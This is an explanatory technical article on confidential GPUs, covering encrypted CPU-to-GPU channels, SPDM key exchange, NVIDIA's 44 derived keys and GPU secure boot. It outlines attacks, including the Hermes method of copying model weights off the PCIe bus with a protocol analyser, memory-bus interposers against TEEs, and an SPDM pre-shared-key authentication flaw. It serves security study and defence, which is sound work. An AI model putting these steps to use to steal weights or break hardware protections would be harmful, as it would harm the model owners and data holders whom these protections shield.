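# Confidential GPUs and encrypted CPU-to-GPU channels for protecting AI models and data

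## What confidential GPUs protect and against whom

A confidential GPU is an accelerator chip that can run AI workloads while keeping the model and the data out of reach of whoever operates the server. It works only with a confidential virtual machine (confidential VM), a software computer that runs on the CPU and whose memory the CPU encrypts. The GPU and the confidential VM also encrypt what they send each other. The best-studied confidential GPUs are NVIDIA's Hopper generation (chiefly the H100) and its newer Blackwell generation.

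Confidential GPUs are needed because most organisations run large models on machines that somebody else controls. A developer may place its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, in a rented data centre, and a hospital may send patient records to a model there as prompts. Disk encryption protects stored files, and TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, protects data crossing a network. Neither protects data while the model is processing it, because processors compute on unencrypted numbers. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) calls this the problem of data in use. On an ordinary server, the weights, prompts and outputs are unencrypted in main memory, in the GPU's own memory, and on PCIe, the bus that connects the GPU to the CPU. The hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines, can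 read any of those machines' memory, and anyone who can attach a recorder to the bus can copy the data crossing it.

### Stealing a model from the bus

*Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020; presented at USENIX Security 2021) showed how much such a recorder can capture. The paper considers a company that sells devices containing a private model, such as surveillance equipment or self-driving car computers, and a customer who wants to keep the model but stop paying for the licence. It assumes the seller has good defences on the CPU, including disk encryption and hardware isolation. The customer puts a PCIe protocol analyser, a commercial debugging instrument, between the CPU and the GPU.

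The recording was harder to interpret than to obtain. A single inference produces millions of packets, many out of order, and only 1% to 2% of them matter. NVIDIA had not documented the command formats, and the traffic contains no labels for layer types, so the researchers first ran models they already knew. Because each type of layer uses its own GPU programs, called kernels, they could match kernel code to layer types and find where each launch command stores the layer's settings. Then they ran the victim model on one image, put the packets in order, looked up the kernels and read the weights.

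They did this with three small image classifiers on three consumer graphics cards. Reconstruction took 5 to 17 minutes. Each copy scored exactly the same as its original on 10,000 test images: 98.25% for a digit recogniser, 93.59% for a VGG network and 91.45% for a ResNet.

These models are tiny by present standards, and the analyser could hold only 4 GB of traffic in each direction. A version of VGG16 with about 500 MB of weights overflowed it because the bus adds so much metadata. Zhu and colleagues pointed to instruments with 64 GB of storage and proposed recording a few layers at a time. The weights of a large language model can run to hundreds of gigabytes, so the 17 minutes are a poor guide to how long stealing one would take. Still, an attacker can buy more recording capacity. The first defence the researchers suggested was encrypting PCIe traffic, but they noted that the GPUs then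 on sale lacked the hardware to do it.

### Why a protected CPU shuts the GPU out

Processor makers started working on the CPU side of the problem earlier. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a machine whose contents the hardware is meant to hide from everything else on the machine, even more privileged software. A confidential VM is a TEE that contains a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. The two main kinds use AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX.

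In both designs, the CPU holds a memory key for each confidential VM that no software can read. Data are unencrypted in the chip's cores and caches, and an engine encrypts them on their way to memory, as Intel (2026) describes. Encryption alone would not stop a hostile hypervisor from overwriting a page with an older encrypted copy of itself, which would restore outdated data to the VM. AMD (2020) prevents this with a table that records the owner of every 4 KB page of memory, and the hardware lets only the owner write to that page. Intel's hardware tags each small block of memory as private or not, and outside software that reads a private block gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. In both designs, the hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time but cannot read the VM's private data.

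Graphics cards, disks and network cards use direct memory access (DMA), which means that they read and write main memory themselves while the CPU does other work. DMA is fast, but it also gives hardware chosen and installed by the server's operator another way into the VM's memory. AMD therefore treats every PCI device as fully untrusted and possibly colluding with the hypervisor. Intel takes the same position in its white paper on TDX, and its processor aborts any DMA that tries to use a private memory key. This applies to GPUs too. Without further checks, the CPU cannot tell a genuine H100 from a malicious card in the same slot.

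The VM can mark some of its pages as shared. The host and its devices can read these pages, so the VM encrypts whatever it puts there. Data pass to the GPU through a shared area called the staging buffer, or "bounce buffer" in NVIDIA's documents. This is enough for a network card, which only delivers encrypted packets and never needs to read their contents. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University (2026) point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of the H100's protections, that a GPU is fundamentally different. It has to compute on the data, so it must hold them unencrypted. It therefore needs a key to decrypt what arrives and its own memory that the host cannot read.

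The key comes from a handshake under SPDM, a standard that hardware components use to authenticate each other and agree on secrets. The protected region is the part of the GPU's memory that the hardware makes inaccessible to the host when the chip starts in confidential mode.

### How the channel hides data and reveals tampering

NVIDIA encrypts the CPU-to-GPU channel with AES-GCM, which provides authenticated encryption: it hides a message and lets the receiver detect any change to it. Dworkin's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, published by NIST, the US standards institute, sets out the standard for AES-GCM.

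Sender and receiver share a secret key K, 256 bits long on NVIDIA's GPUs. Each message also gets an initialization vector (IV), a 96-bit number that may be public but must never occur twice with the same key. The AES function turns the key, the IV and a running block count into a block of random-looking bits, and the sender combines these with a block of the message by exclusive-or (⊕), an operation that undoes itself when repeated:

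C_i = P_i ⊕ AES_K(IV ‖ count_i)

Here P_i is a block of plain data, C_i is the encrypted block that an eavesdropper sees, and ‖ joins two numbers end to end. The receiver computes the same random-looking bits and applies exclusive-or again to recover P_i. An IV must not be repeated with the same key because two messages that share both also share the random-looking bits, which cancel to give C_i ⊕ C′_i = P_i ⊕ P′_i. An eavesdropper who knows or guesses one message can then read the other.

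Encryption alone doesn't stop an attacker from altering the data. An attacker who flips one bit of the ciphertext C_i flips the same bit of the plaintext P_i, even without knowing its value. So the sender attaches a tag, a short code computed from the encrypted message, the key and the IV. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. An attacker without the key has a negligible chance of producing a valid tag.

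An attacker could still record a valid message and send it again later. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that each end guards against this by keeping its own count of messages and deriving the IV from that count. The receiver ignores any IV that arrives with the data and uses the next one in its own sequence, so an old message fails the tag check.

### The stated threat model

A threat model lists what an attacker may do without the protection failing. NVIDIA's, as Gu and colleagues describe it, assumes a powerful attacker who controls the server's boot firmware, operating system, hypervisor and attached devices, and who can record and change everything on the bus between CPU and GPU. The attacker may also load different firmware onto the GPU, move the GPU from one VM to another, or remove and reinsert it. Below, "host" means the server's own software and the people who run it, all of which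 the design treats as untrusted.

Nertney and Mandakolathur's threat model covers software attacks, cryptographic attacks, replay, attempts to return software or data to an older version, and what they call basic physical attacks. Their leading example of snooping on the hardware is the PCIe analyser, so the threat model includes the Hermes method. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's GPU also switches off its debugging port and its performance counters, from which an observer might infer what the chip is computing. It limits the server's remote-management processor to basic information about the card's health.

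Denial of service is out of scope because encryption can't stop whoever runs the machine from cutting the power or refusing to schedule the VM. Cutting the power interrupts the customer's service but doesn't expose their secrets, since the channel's temporary session keys exist only while the VM and the GPU are running.

NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip package to probe the wiring or memory inside, and judge that an attempt would probably destroy the silicon. The exclusion matters because the data in the protected region are unencrypted. The argument for it is that a data-centre GPU's memory is stacked inside the same package as the processor, whereas a CPU's memory sits on separate modules, connected by copper traces that a probe can reach.

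AMD also lists the confidential VM itself among the trusted parts. The VM holds the weights and prompts before they reach the GPU, and it has full authority to configure the GPU. An intruder who gets into the VM through a bug in the inference software gains the same access and control, and nothing in the GPU can prevent that.

### Where the CPU makers draw the line

NVIDIA's white paper lists as a goal that interposers on buses "such as PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or code". An interposer is a small circuit board that an attacker places between a processor and a memory module to observe or disturb their traffic. NVIDIA can pursue this goal on PCIe with its own hardware, but the CPU controls DDR memory, and CPU makers promise less protection against interposers.

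AMD's 2020 white paper covers the cold-boot attack, in which a thief removes memory chips and reads them elsewhere. It excludes attacks on memory integrity through the DDR bus while the VM is running, on the grounds that they are complex and need a lot of local access. Intel's TDX white paper claims broader protection. It includes capturing, modifying and relocating memory contents on a live bus among the attacks that TDX helps to resist, but excludes physical replay.

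Researchers tested these positions in October 2025 by using an interposer on server memory to extract secrets from running TEEs. AMD's brief notice, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), says the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. This exclusion is broader than the 2020 wording, which referred to integrity attacks, since it also covers this attack on confidentiality. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), published the same day, reaffirms the company's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope.

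Intel had made that statement about two earlier interposer attacks on SGX, its older TEE for single programs. It explained that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against a physical attacker and no integrity or replay protection. It recommended an optional mode that stores an integrity code with each block of memory. The code helps when an attacker redirects or changes data, but it cannot stop an attacker who only reads it. Intel also advised customers to find out how well the operator physically protects the machines they rely on.

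A buyer of a confidential GPU gets uneven protection against an attacker who physically probes the hardware. The bus to the GPU is protected. The model's weights usually pass through the CPU's memory first, and that memory is protected against thieves who remove the chips but much less against a technician with time and access to the running server. The adversary all three companies protect against is an administrator who has every password but never touches the hardware.

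### From research designs to the H100

The main ideas predate the product. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) proposed changing the GPU's command processor, the unit that receives work from the CPU. Ordinarily, the driver, which the host controls, manages the GPU's memory directly. Under Graviton, the driver must go through the command processor, which tracks who owns each piece of memory and blocks requests that would expose one user's data to another. Graviton also encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPU. It leaves the GPU's memory unencrypted because memory inside the package is hard to tap, a reason still used today. Volos and colleagues could only emulate the new hardware, using real NVIDIA cards, and measured slowdowns of 17% to 33%, mostly from encryption.

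A year later, in *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs*, Jang, Tang and colleagues (2019) proposed HIX, a design that requires no changes to the GPU. HIX moves the driver into an SGX enclave and modifies the CPU and the PCIe controller so that the operating system cannot redirect the driver's traffic once the system is set up. On an emulated machine with a real GPU, it reduced speed by 26% on average. Because the GPU is unchanged, physical attacks on the PCIe bus are out of scope.

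Neither design dealt with side channels, meaning indirect clues such as timing. In *Telekine*, Hunt, Jia and colleagues criticised the early proposals for this and demonstrated an attack. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary, the attack used the running time of a model's GPU kernels to predict how the model had classified an image.

Graviton and HIX both needed hardware changes that their designers could only emulate. Other researchers worked in software instead. SAGE, according to Gu and colleagues, used an SGX enclave to establish trust in the GPU, and Honeycomb analysed GPU programs as they were loaded. NVIDIA was able to change the chip itself, and Gu and colleagues identify the resulting H100 as the first commercial confidential GPU. According to the company's white paper, early access began in July 2023 and general access in February 2024. The H100 is closer to Graviton than to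 HIX, with an encrypted link and unencrypted memory inside a trusted package. Much of the chip remains closed to inspection, so Gu and colleagues had to infer what its security processors do by instrumenting the drivers and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. NVIDIA's own accounts differ on some points, such as which processor produces the evidence of the GPU's identity.

### One request from end to end

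In this example, a customer checks signed evidence of the server's hardware and firmware (attestation), then gives the confidential VM the key to the model's weights. The VM loads the weights into the GPU, and a user sends a prompt and receives an answer. The table shows the data's path along the usual route through a staging buffer. The user's TLS connection ends inside the confidential VM in this example. If it ended at a gateway that the operator runs, the operator could read the prompt there.

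| Point on the route | State of the data | What protects them |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the server's disk | Encrypted | Disk key held by the customer and the confidential VM |
| Prompt on the network and in the host's network card | Encrypted | TLS |
| CPU cores and caches running the confidential VM | Plain | The CPU's access checks |
| Private memory of the confidential VM | Encrypted | Memory key inside the CPU |
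| Staging buffer in shared memory | Encrypted | AES-GCM under a session key |
| PCIe bus | Encrypted | The same AES-GCM encryption |
| GPU cores and protected region | Plain | The GPU's barriers against the host, and its package |
| NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, if the model needs several | Plain on Hopper, encrypted on Blackwell | On Hopper, no encryption |
| Answer on PCIe and in the staging buffer | Encrypted | AES-GCM under a session key for the return direction |
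| Answer inside the confidential VM | Plain in the CPU, encrypted in memory | As for the prompt |
| Answer on the network | Encrypted | TLS |

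## How the CPU and GPU authenticate and agree on keys

AES-GCM protects traffic on the bus only if the confidential VM and the GPU share a secret key that nobody else has. When the machine starts, they share no secret, and their only connection is the bus, whose traffic the host can record and alter. They use SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, to agree on keys. DMTF, an industry association that writes hardware management standards, publishes SPDM for many kinds of components besides GPUs.

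SPDM works by request and response. The side that opens the connection is the requester and the other is the responder, and they keep these roles until the connection closes. Gu and colleagues found that on the H100, the requester is part of NVIDIA's driver inside the confidential VM, and the responder runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small control processor inside the GPU. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) gives the general order of messages.

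### Before the key exchange

The driver opens with three requests. GET_VERSION returns the versions of SPDM that the GPU supports, and GET_CAPABILITIES returns what it can do, such as signing or encrypting messages. With NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS, the two sides pick a hash function, a signature scheme and a key-exchange method that both support. Neither side signs or encrypts these messages, because they have not yet agreed how. An attacker on the bus could therefore edit the lists so that the two sides settle on the weakest option they share (a downgrade attack). To detect such edits, both sides keep a record of the messages, and the GPU signs its copy during the key exchange. If the messages were changed, the two records differ and the signature check fails. This works only if every signature scheme the driver accepts is sound, because an attacker who can break the weakest one could select it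 and forge the GPU's signature.

Next the driver identifies the GPU. GET_DIGESTS returns short hashes of the certificate chains stored on the device, and GET_CERTIFICATE returns a full chain if the driver doesn't already have it. Each certificate contains a public key and a signature from the level above, up to a root certificate that the driver already trusts. A forged chain fails verification because it doesn't lead back to that root. A copy of a real GPU's chain passes, since certificates are public and the GPU signs nothing new at this point, so later messages test whether the device holds the matching private key.

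In the CHALLENGE test, the driver sends a fresh random number, or nonce, and the GPU signs it with its private key. Replaying an old answer fails because the nonce has changed. However, a fake card in the slot could relay the challenge to a genuine GPU elsewhere and return its reply. A correct answer therefore shows that a real GPU is reachable, but not that later traffic will go to it.

GET_MEASUREMENTS returns hashes (or sometimes the raw data) of the GPU's firmware and settings, called measurements. Signing is optional, but a driver that relies on measurements outside an encrypted session has to request a signature, because an attacker can replace an unsigned hash of tampered firmware with the hash of the proper version.

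CHALLENGE and GET_MEASUREMENTS are optional. In *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, a mathematical analysis of the protocol, Cremers, Dax and Naska (2024) note that leaving them out does not affect the session that follows. The key exchange has its own signature.

### The key exchange

SPDM's usual key exchange is the Diffie-Hellman method, which lets two parties create a shared secret while an eavesdropper reads everything they send. Both start from a public number g. The driver picks a random secret a, the GPU picks a random secret b, and they exchange

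A = g^a and B = g^b

Each then raises the value it received to its own secret power, and both arrive at the same number:

S = B^a = A^b = g^(ab)

The arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a large prime, or uses points on an elliptic curve. For example, with g = 5 and the prime 23, a driver that picks 6 sends 8, a GPU that picks 15 sends 19, and both compute S = 2. Working backwards from 8 to 6 is easy with numbers this small, but at full size no known method can do it on an ordinary computer in any useful time.

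The driver's KEY_EXCHANGE message contains A, along with a 32-byte nonce and half of a session number. The GPU's reply contains B, along with its own nonce and the other half of the session number. Without further protection, an attacker on the bus could replace both A and B with a value M = g^m, and so share one secret with the driver and another with the GPU. The attacker could then read each message and re-encrypt it for the other side.

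The GPU's reply therefore also includes a signature over the transcript, the record of the conversation so far:

T = VCA ‖ H(certificates) ‖ KEY_EXCHANGE ‖ KEY_EXCHANGE_RSP

VCA stands for the version, capabilities and algorithm messages, H is the hash function, and the last item is the GPU's reply without its signature and final check value. If an attacker has replaced A with M, the GPU signs a transcript containing M, but the driver checks the signature against a transcript containing A, so the check fails. The attacker cannot forge a valid signature without the GPU's private key. A fake card can still relay the whole exchange to a genuine GPU elsewhere, but then the driver and that GPU hold the session keys, and the fake card receives only ciphertext.

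The GPU's reply ends with an HMAC, a hash that mixes in a secret key, computed over the transcript to confirm that the GPU has derived the same keys as the driver. The driver answers with FINISH, which contains its own HMAC over the longer transcript, and the GPU closes the handshake with FINISH_RSP. If an attacker changes any of these messages, a check fails. Dropping them prevents the session from opening, but denial of service is outside the threat model.

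SPDM always authenticates the responder in this exchange, but authenticating the requester is optional. The requester includes a signature in FINISH only if the responder requires one. Authentication of both sides is called mutual authentication in the standard.

### From the shared secret to session keys

The parties do not encrypt with S directly. They pass it through a chain of one-way functions, which Cremers and colleagues set out and which looks like this in slightly simplified form:

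handshake = HMAC(0…0, S)

handshake_req = HKDF(handshake, "req", TH1)

finished_req = HKDF(handshake_req, "finished")

master = HMAC(HKDF(handshake, "derive"), constant)

data_req = HKDF(master, TH2)

key_req = HKDF(data_req, "key")

HKDF is a standard function that derives several secrets from one, using a text label or other input to make each result different. "Req" marks the requester's direction, and the responder's direction has a parallel set. TH1 is the hash of the transcript up to the GPU's key-exchange reply, and TH2 is the hash of the complete handshake. The finished keys produce the HMACs in the last messages of the handshake, and key_req encrypts data afterwards. The keys depend on the transcript hashes, so two sides that have different transcripts derive different keys and cannot communicate. Either side can later replace the keys without repeating the handshake by applying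 HKDF to the old data secret with the label "traffic".

The two sides choose new values of a and b for each session and can discard them afterwards, which gives the scheme forward secrecy. An attacker who records the bus traffic and later extracts the GPU's identity key still cannot decrypt the recording, because that key is used only to sign messages and S does not depend on it.

Most of this resembles TLS 1.3, the current version of TLS, which also combines a temporary Diffie-Hellman exchange with a signature over the transcript and a closing HMAC. TLS derives its keys through a similar chain of HMAC and HKDF steps. Normally only the website proves its identity to the visitor, much as only the GPU proves its identity to its driver.

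TLS 1.3 and SPDM differ in the order of their messages and in how strictly they specify that order. A TLS 1.3 client sends its Diffie-Hellman value and its list of algorithms in its opening message, and the server encrypts its certificate. SPDM negotiates algorithms first, which takes more round trips, and typically fetches the certificate in the clear, which lets an observer on the bus identify the device. SPDM also has messages for firmware measurements, which ordinary TLS lacks.

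SPDM lets the parties authenticate in several ways. Cremers and colleagues point out that version 1.2 does not label the keys it derives with the authentication method used, whereas TLS 1.3 labels its keys consistently. This difference turned out to matter for security. Version 1.2 also lacks an explicit state machine showing which messages may follow which. It describes each message and the conditions for sending it, but leaves implementers to work out the permitted sequences.

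### One master secret, 44 keys

NVIDIA uses the SPDM session to set up a master secret between the driver and the GSP, and every key that protects the bus is derived from that secret. Gu and colleagues are inconsistent about when this happens. In one passage the session comes before the GSP launches its main resource-management firmware, and in another the GSP starts negotiating once that firmware is running.

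The derived keys they list add up to 44 on an H100. Six belong to the GSP and six to SEC2, a security processor that decrypts and checks incoming data and commands. The other 32 belong to the copy engines, which move data between main memory and the GPU's memory and have their own AES hardware.

| GPU engine | What the keys protect | Direction | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSP | Management commands and replies | Both | 2 |
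| GSP | Memory transfers through the GSP | Both | 2 |
| GSP | Reports of memory faults, with one key for faults the GPU can retry and one for the rest | GPU to CPU | 2 |
| SEC2 | Work submitted to SEC2, with an encryption key and an HMAC key each for user and kernel mode | CPU to GPU | 4 |
| SEC2 | Commands to erase freed memory, with an encryption key and an HMAC key | CPU to GPU | 2 |
| Eight logical copy engines | Bulk data, with separate keys for each direction and for user and kernel mode | Both | 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 |
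| Total | | | 44 |

SEC2 can decrypt and verify but cannot encrypt, so it has keys for only one direction. User mode here means the part of NVIDIA's CUDA software that runs inside an ordinary application, and kernel mode means the drivers in the VM's operating system.

Using a separate key for each direction is more complex than sharing one key, but safer. If the CPU and GPU shared a key and started their IV counters at the same number, their first messages would use the same IV, which AES-GCM forbids. Separate keys prevent this. They also stop an attacker from sending a message back to its sender and having it accepted as a genuine reply.

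Eight copy engines working in parallel under one key would have to coordinate their IVs constantly. Giving each engine its own keys lets it count independently. Channels on the same engine still share keys within each mode but keep their own counters, so the design also has to keep the channels' IVs from overlapping.

Splitting the keys between user and kernel mode limits what a faulty or hostile application inside the VM can do. The application's part of the driver must hold the user keys to send its own work, but stealing them does not expose the kernel's keys. HKDF is one-way, so a stolen session key reveals neither the master secret nor any of the other 43 keys.

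Anyone who obtains the master secret can derive all the keys. The driver computes this secret inside the confidential VM, so the GPU channel can be no safer than the VM's memory. On current servers, that memory is vulnerable to interposer attacks, which AMD and Intel exclude from their threat models.

### Proving the protocol secure, and breaking it

An unexpected sequence of messages can let an attacker break a protocol even when its cryptography is sound. Cremers, Dax and Naska looked for such sequences with Tamarin, a program that either proves that a protocol has a given property or produces an attack. Tamarin models the cryptography as perfect and the attacker as able to read, drop, change and invent messages. NVIDIA's threat model allows an attacker to do the same on the bus.

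SPDM 1.2 can set up a session with certificates, with public keys that each side received at the factory, or with a pre-shared symmetric key (PSK), a secret that both sides already hold. *Formal Analysis of SPDM* (2023) split the protocol into four models because it was too large for the Tamarin prover to handle in one piece. There was one model for each kind of session and one for the identity and measurement messages. The paper proved that each model kept its keys secret and authenticated the parties correctly, but it did not check what happens when one device supports several modes at once.

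Their later paper combined everything into a single model that has 71 rules, compared with 22 to 41 in the earlier models, and allows any number of devices and sessions to run at the same time. Tamarin found an attack on PSK mode that requires no secrets. The researchers had expected the protocol to be secure, though hard to prove secure.

The attack works because the closing HMAC proves less in certificate mode than in PSK mode. In PSK mode, the parties calculate the handshake secret from the PSK instead of S, so only a requester that knows the PSK can send a correct HMAC, and the responder uses this to identify it. In certificate mode, the HMAC shows only that the requester took part in the Diffie-Hellman exchange, which anyone can do.

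The attacker begins an ordinary certificate session, sends a Diffie-Hellman value and derives the same keys as the responder. Instead of FINISH, the attacker then sends PSK_FINISH, the closing message of PSK mode, with an HMAC made from the Diffie-Hellman keys. The vulnerable responder does not record which mode the session began in. It finds finished keys in storage, treats the missing PSK messages as blanks in the transcript, and computes the same HMAC as the attacker. It then accepts the attacker as the holder of the PSK and opens a mutually authenticated session.

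Cremers and colleagues reproduced this attack on libspdm, DMTF's reference implementation, by replacing one function call in the requester's code. The attack worked on version 2.3.1, and they confirmed the flaw as far back as version 1.0.0, from December 2021. A separate Rust implementation was also vulnerable. DMTF rated the flaw critical, at 9.0 out of 10, and released a patch about two months after receiving the report.

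To fix this, the responder only needs to set a flag when the session begins, recording whether the session uses a PSK, and reject any closing message of the wrong type. DMTF added this check to libspdm and version 1.3 of the standard. With the flag added to the model, Tamarin proved that the session secret stays secret and that both sides authenticate correctly in all three modes. It also proved that measurements arrive as the device sent them. The researchers still recommend recording the exact mode, since a yes-or-no flag doesn't show whether a session uses certificates or factory-installed public keys.

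Public accounts of the flaw disagree about which versions it affected and whether the specification was at fault. NIST's *CVE-2023-31127 Detail*, in the US vulnerability database, lists libspdm versions before 2.3.1 as affected, but Cremers and colleagues successfully attacked 2.3.1. The entry also mentions a possible patch for the 2.3 branch in 2.3.2, which fits the researchers' account better. It attributes the flaw to libspdm and not to the specification, but the researchers checked the attack against version 1.2.1 of the specification and found that the text allowed every step. DMTF's decision to add an explicit check to the next version supports their finding.

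### Whether the flaw reached NVIDIA's GPUs

According to the entry, the attack works only if the responder supports both Diffie-Hellman and PSK sessions, uses the form of PSK session in which the requester also proves its identity, and requires mutual authentication. Requesters are unaffected. Cremers and colleagues list NVIDIA among the companies that implement SPDM, but they ran the attack only in software, on the C and Rust libraries, and not on a GPU.

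It is unclear whether NVIDIA's firmware ever met these conditions, but there are good reasons to doubt it. A cloud GPU passes from one customer's VM to another's, and those VMs did not exist when NVIDIA made the chip. Installing a shared secret on both sides in advance would therefore be awkward. Gu and colleagues also describe a GPU that proves its identity with certificates.

Even a vulnerable GPU would expose less than one might expect from the severity score. The attack deceives the GPU, as the responder, about who is connecting, so a host could open its own session with a GPU that was meant to refuse unknown requesters. The attack does not let a fake GPU deceive the driver, and it reveals nothing about a session the driver has already opened. To receive a customer's weights, the host would still have to get past the driver's check of the GPU's signature, which the attack does not affect.

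The Tamarin proofs cover only the standard's rules, so they would not detect a programming error in the GSP's closed firmware, a weak random-number generator or a timing leak. The model includes SPDM's own session keys but not NVIDIA's derivation of the 44 keys. The standard also lets manufacturers add their own messages, and Cremers and colleagues warn that one badly designed addition could undo most of the guarantees. They also warn that devices may keep using stored certificates after they expire, because devices check a certificate's validity only when they first store it.

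### The standard today

SPDM has changed since the version analyzed with Tamarin. According to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025), version 1.0 covered only identity and measurements, and version 1.1 added encrypted sessions. Version 1.3 added event notifications and support for several identity keys on one device. Version 1.4, published in May 2025, added post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers.

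Such a computer could recover a from A, and with it the shared secret S, the master secret and all 44 keys. An attacker could record the bus now and wait. Signatures are a less urgent problem, because forging one helps only while a handshake is under way. Version 1.4 covers both. For signatures it offers two new schemes, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, and for the key exchange it offers ML-KEM, which replaces Diffie-Hellman with three steps:

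(ek, dk) = KeyGen()

(K, c) = Encaps(ek, m)

K = Decaps(dk, c)

The driver generates a temporary public key ek and private key dk, and sends ek in KEY_EXCHANGE. The GPU picks a random 32-byte value m, uses it with ek to produce a secret K and a ciphertext c, and returns c. The driver recovers K from c with dk. K replaces S, and the signatures, HMACs and key derivation continue as before.

SPDM 1.4 has no hybrid mode, a common precaution in which a system runs a post-quantum algorithm alongside an older one so that an attacker has to break both. The two sides must choose either Diffie-Hellman or ML-KEM. If they choose ML-KEM, which is much younger than Diffie-Hellman, an unexpected weakness in it would expose the session. DMTF (2025) presents version 1.4 as aligned with CNSA 2.0, the set of algorithms that the US National Security Agency has chosen for the transition to post-quantum cryptography.

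SPDM became an international standard in February 2026 as *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (ISO/IEC 25706:2026). The collection also contains the companion documents on encrypting messages once a session is open. DMTF expects the standard to speed SPDM's adoption and make products from different companies work together more easily. The standard reproduces SPDM 1.3.1, although DMTF had already updated the 1.3 branch to 1.3.3 in October 2025. Version 1.3.1 includes the repair to PSK mode but predates SPDM's post-quantum algorithms, so a device can conform to the standard and still send traffic that a quantum computer could one day decrypt.

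The H100's confidential mode became generally available fifteen months before SPDM 1.4 was released. NVIDIA ships the GSP's firmware with its driver, so it could in principle change the key exchange on existing cards through an update, but it cannot replace the identity key burned into each chip at the factory.

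## How the GPU starts in confidential mode and closes its memory

The signature in the SPDM handshake lets the driver verify that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA chip. This would offer little protection if the host could load its own firmware onto the chip or read the weights from its memory over PCIe. The GPU blocks both during startup, before it accepts any data from the confidential VM.

### The host picks the mode, and a reset applies it

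An H100 can run with confidential mode off, with it on, or in a developer-tools mode meant for profiling. A small non-volatile memory chip on the card stores the setting. In *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a 2023 talk for NVIDIA and Microsoft, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explained that the host writes the setting over PCIe or through the server's remote-management processor. A new setting takes effect only when the GPU resets.

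The untrusted host chooses the mode, but the GPU's signed report includes that setting, so a customer who reads the report before releasing any secrets will notice if it is wrong. The host also can't turn protection off halfway through a job to read the memory, because doing so requires a reset, which wipes the memory.

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes a lock that blocks all access to the GPU's memory during the reset. While the lock is on, firmware erases the memory and clears the registers. It then sets up a firewall, and only then switches on PCIe. If PCIe came on earlier, the host could read the previous customer's data before the wipe finished. The lock also stops a cold-boot attack, in which someone restarts the machine quickly to read data still left in the memory chips. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the wipe happens whichever mode the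 GPU is leaving or entering, so restarting in the unprotected mode doesn't recover any data.

### A chain of signed firmware

The first processor to run is the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small controller inside the GPU. It starts as soon as the chip has power, using code in read-only memory that nobody can change, and this code checks the FSP's own firmware. Some boards also have a separate security chip that checks the same firmware first, according to NVIDIA's reply in the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*

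The GPU System Processor (GSP), which answers the driver's SPDM requests, starts next. Its firmware has two parts: a small first stage and a much larger resource manager. Gu and colleagues and the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describe the sequence:

1. The driver places both parts in unprotected main memory. It sends the FSP the address of the first stage, with a hash, a public key and a signature.
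2. The FSP copies the first stage, checks the signature and starts it.
3. The first stage reserves some GPU memory, copies the resource manager into it and checks that too.
4. The resource manager starts running on the GSP.

The host can alter either part while it sits in main memory, but the signature check then fails. Copying the firmware before checking it prevents the host from swapping it after it has passed. The driver's message includes the public key, so the check is useless unless the FSP also confirms that the key belongs to NVIDIA. The kernel documentation doesn't describe this step, but chips commonly do it by comparing the key with a hash fixed in the silicon.

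A valid signature proves that NVIDIA issued the firmware, but the firmware may still have bugs. Old versions with known flaws also have valid signatures. NVIDIA can revoke these versions, and customers can check the firmware version in the signed report.

SEC2, the security processor that decrypts and checks incoming commands, comes last in the order given in the forum thread. On the older Ampere GPUs, it came first and helped start the GSP. According to the kernel documentation, SEC2 plays no part in starting the GSP on Hopper or Blackwell, but Gu and colleagues found driver code suggesting that it can on Blackwell.

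Once the GSP is running, the driver and the GPU agree on keys, and the customer checks the signed report. The driver still won't accept work until someone sets a "ready" flag. Either NVIDIA's attestation software or the user can set this flag (NVIDIA, 2025, release notes for Trusted Computing Solutions), so the flag doesn't prove that anyone checked the report.

### Which roles NVIDIA documents

In the forum thread *About CE and SEC2*, a developer asked how SEC2 and the copy engines work together. NVIDIA answered that these were internal names and that it did not document them further. Gu and colleagues filled some of the gaps with inferences from the drivers and patents, but a few roles remain uncertain.

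| Role | Engine | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and starting the GSP's firmware | FSP | Linux kernel documentation |
| Answering SPDM requests | GSP | NVIDIA's forum reply and the driver's code |
| Moving data in and out of protected memory | Copy engines | NVIDIA's 2023 talk |
| Erasing memory that a program has freed | SEC2 | Commands that Gu and colleagues traced in the driver |
| Creating the protected region and entering confidential mode | SEC2 or FSP | Inferred: the patents point to SEC2, the 2023 talk to the FSP |
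| Signing the GPU's reports | GSP, SEC2 or FSP | Conflicting: the forum reply names the GSP, the patents SEC2, the talk the FSP |

Gu and colleagues argue that it makes no difference to security whether the FSP or SEC2 sets up confidential mode and produces the reports, because both are inside the trusted boundary. That is true against an attacker who has to break in from outside. Which processor does which job matters more when judging how serious a newly found bug in one of them is, because that depends on what the processor does.

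### The protected region

In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory is in the protected region. The small remainder holds encrypted commands and data moving between GPUs. One firewall blocks the CPU from accessing the protected region, and another blocks GPUs connected over NVLink.

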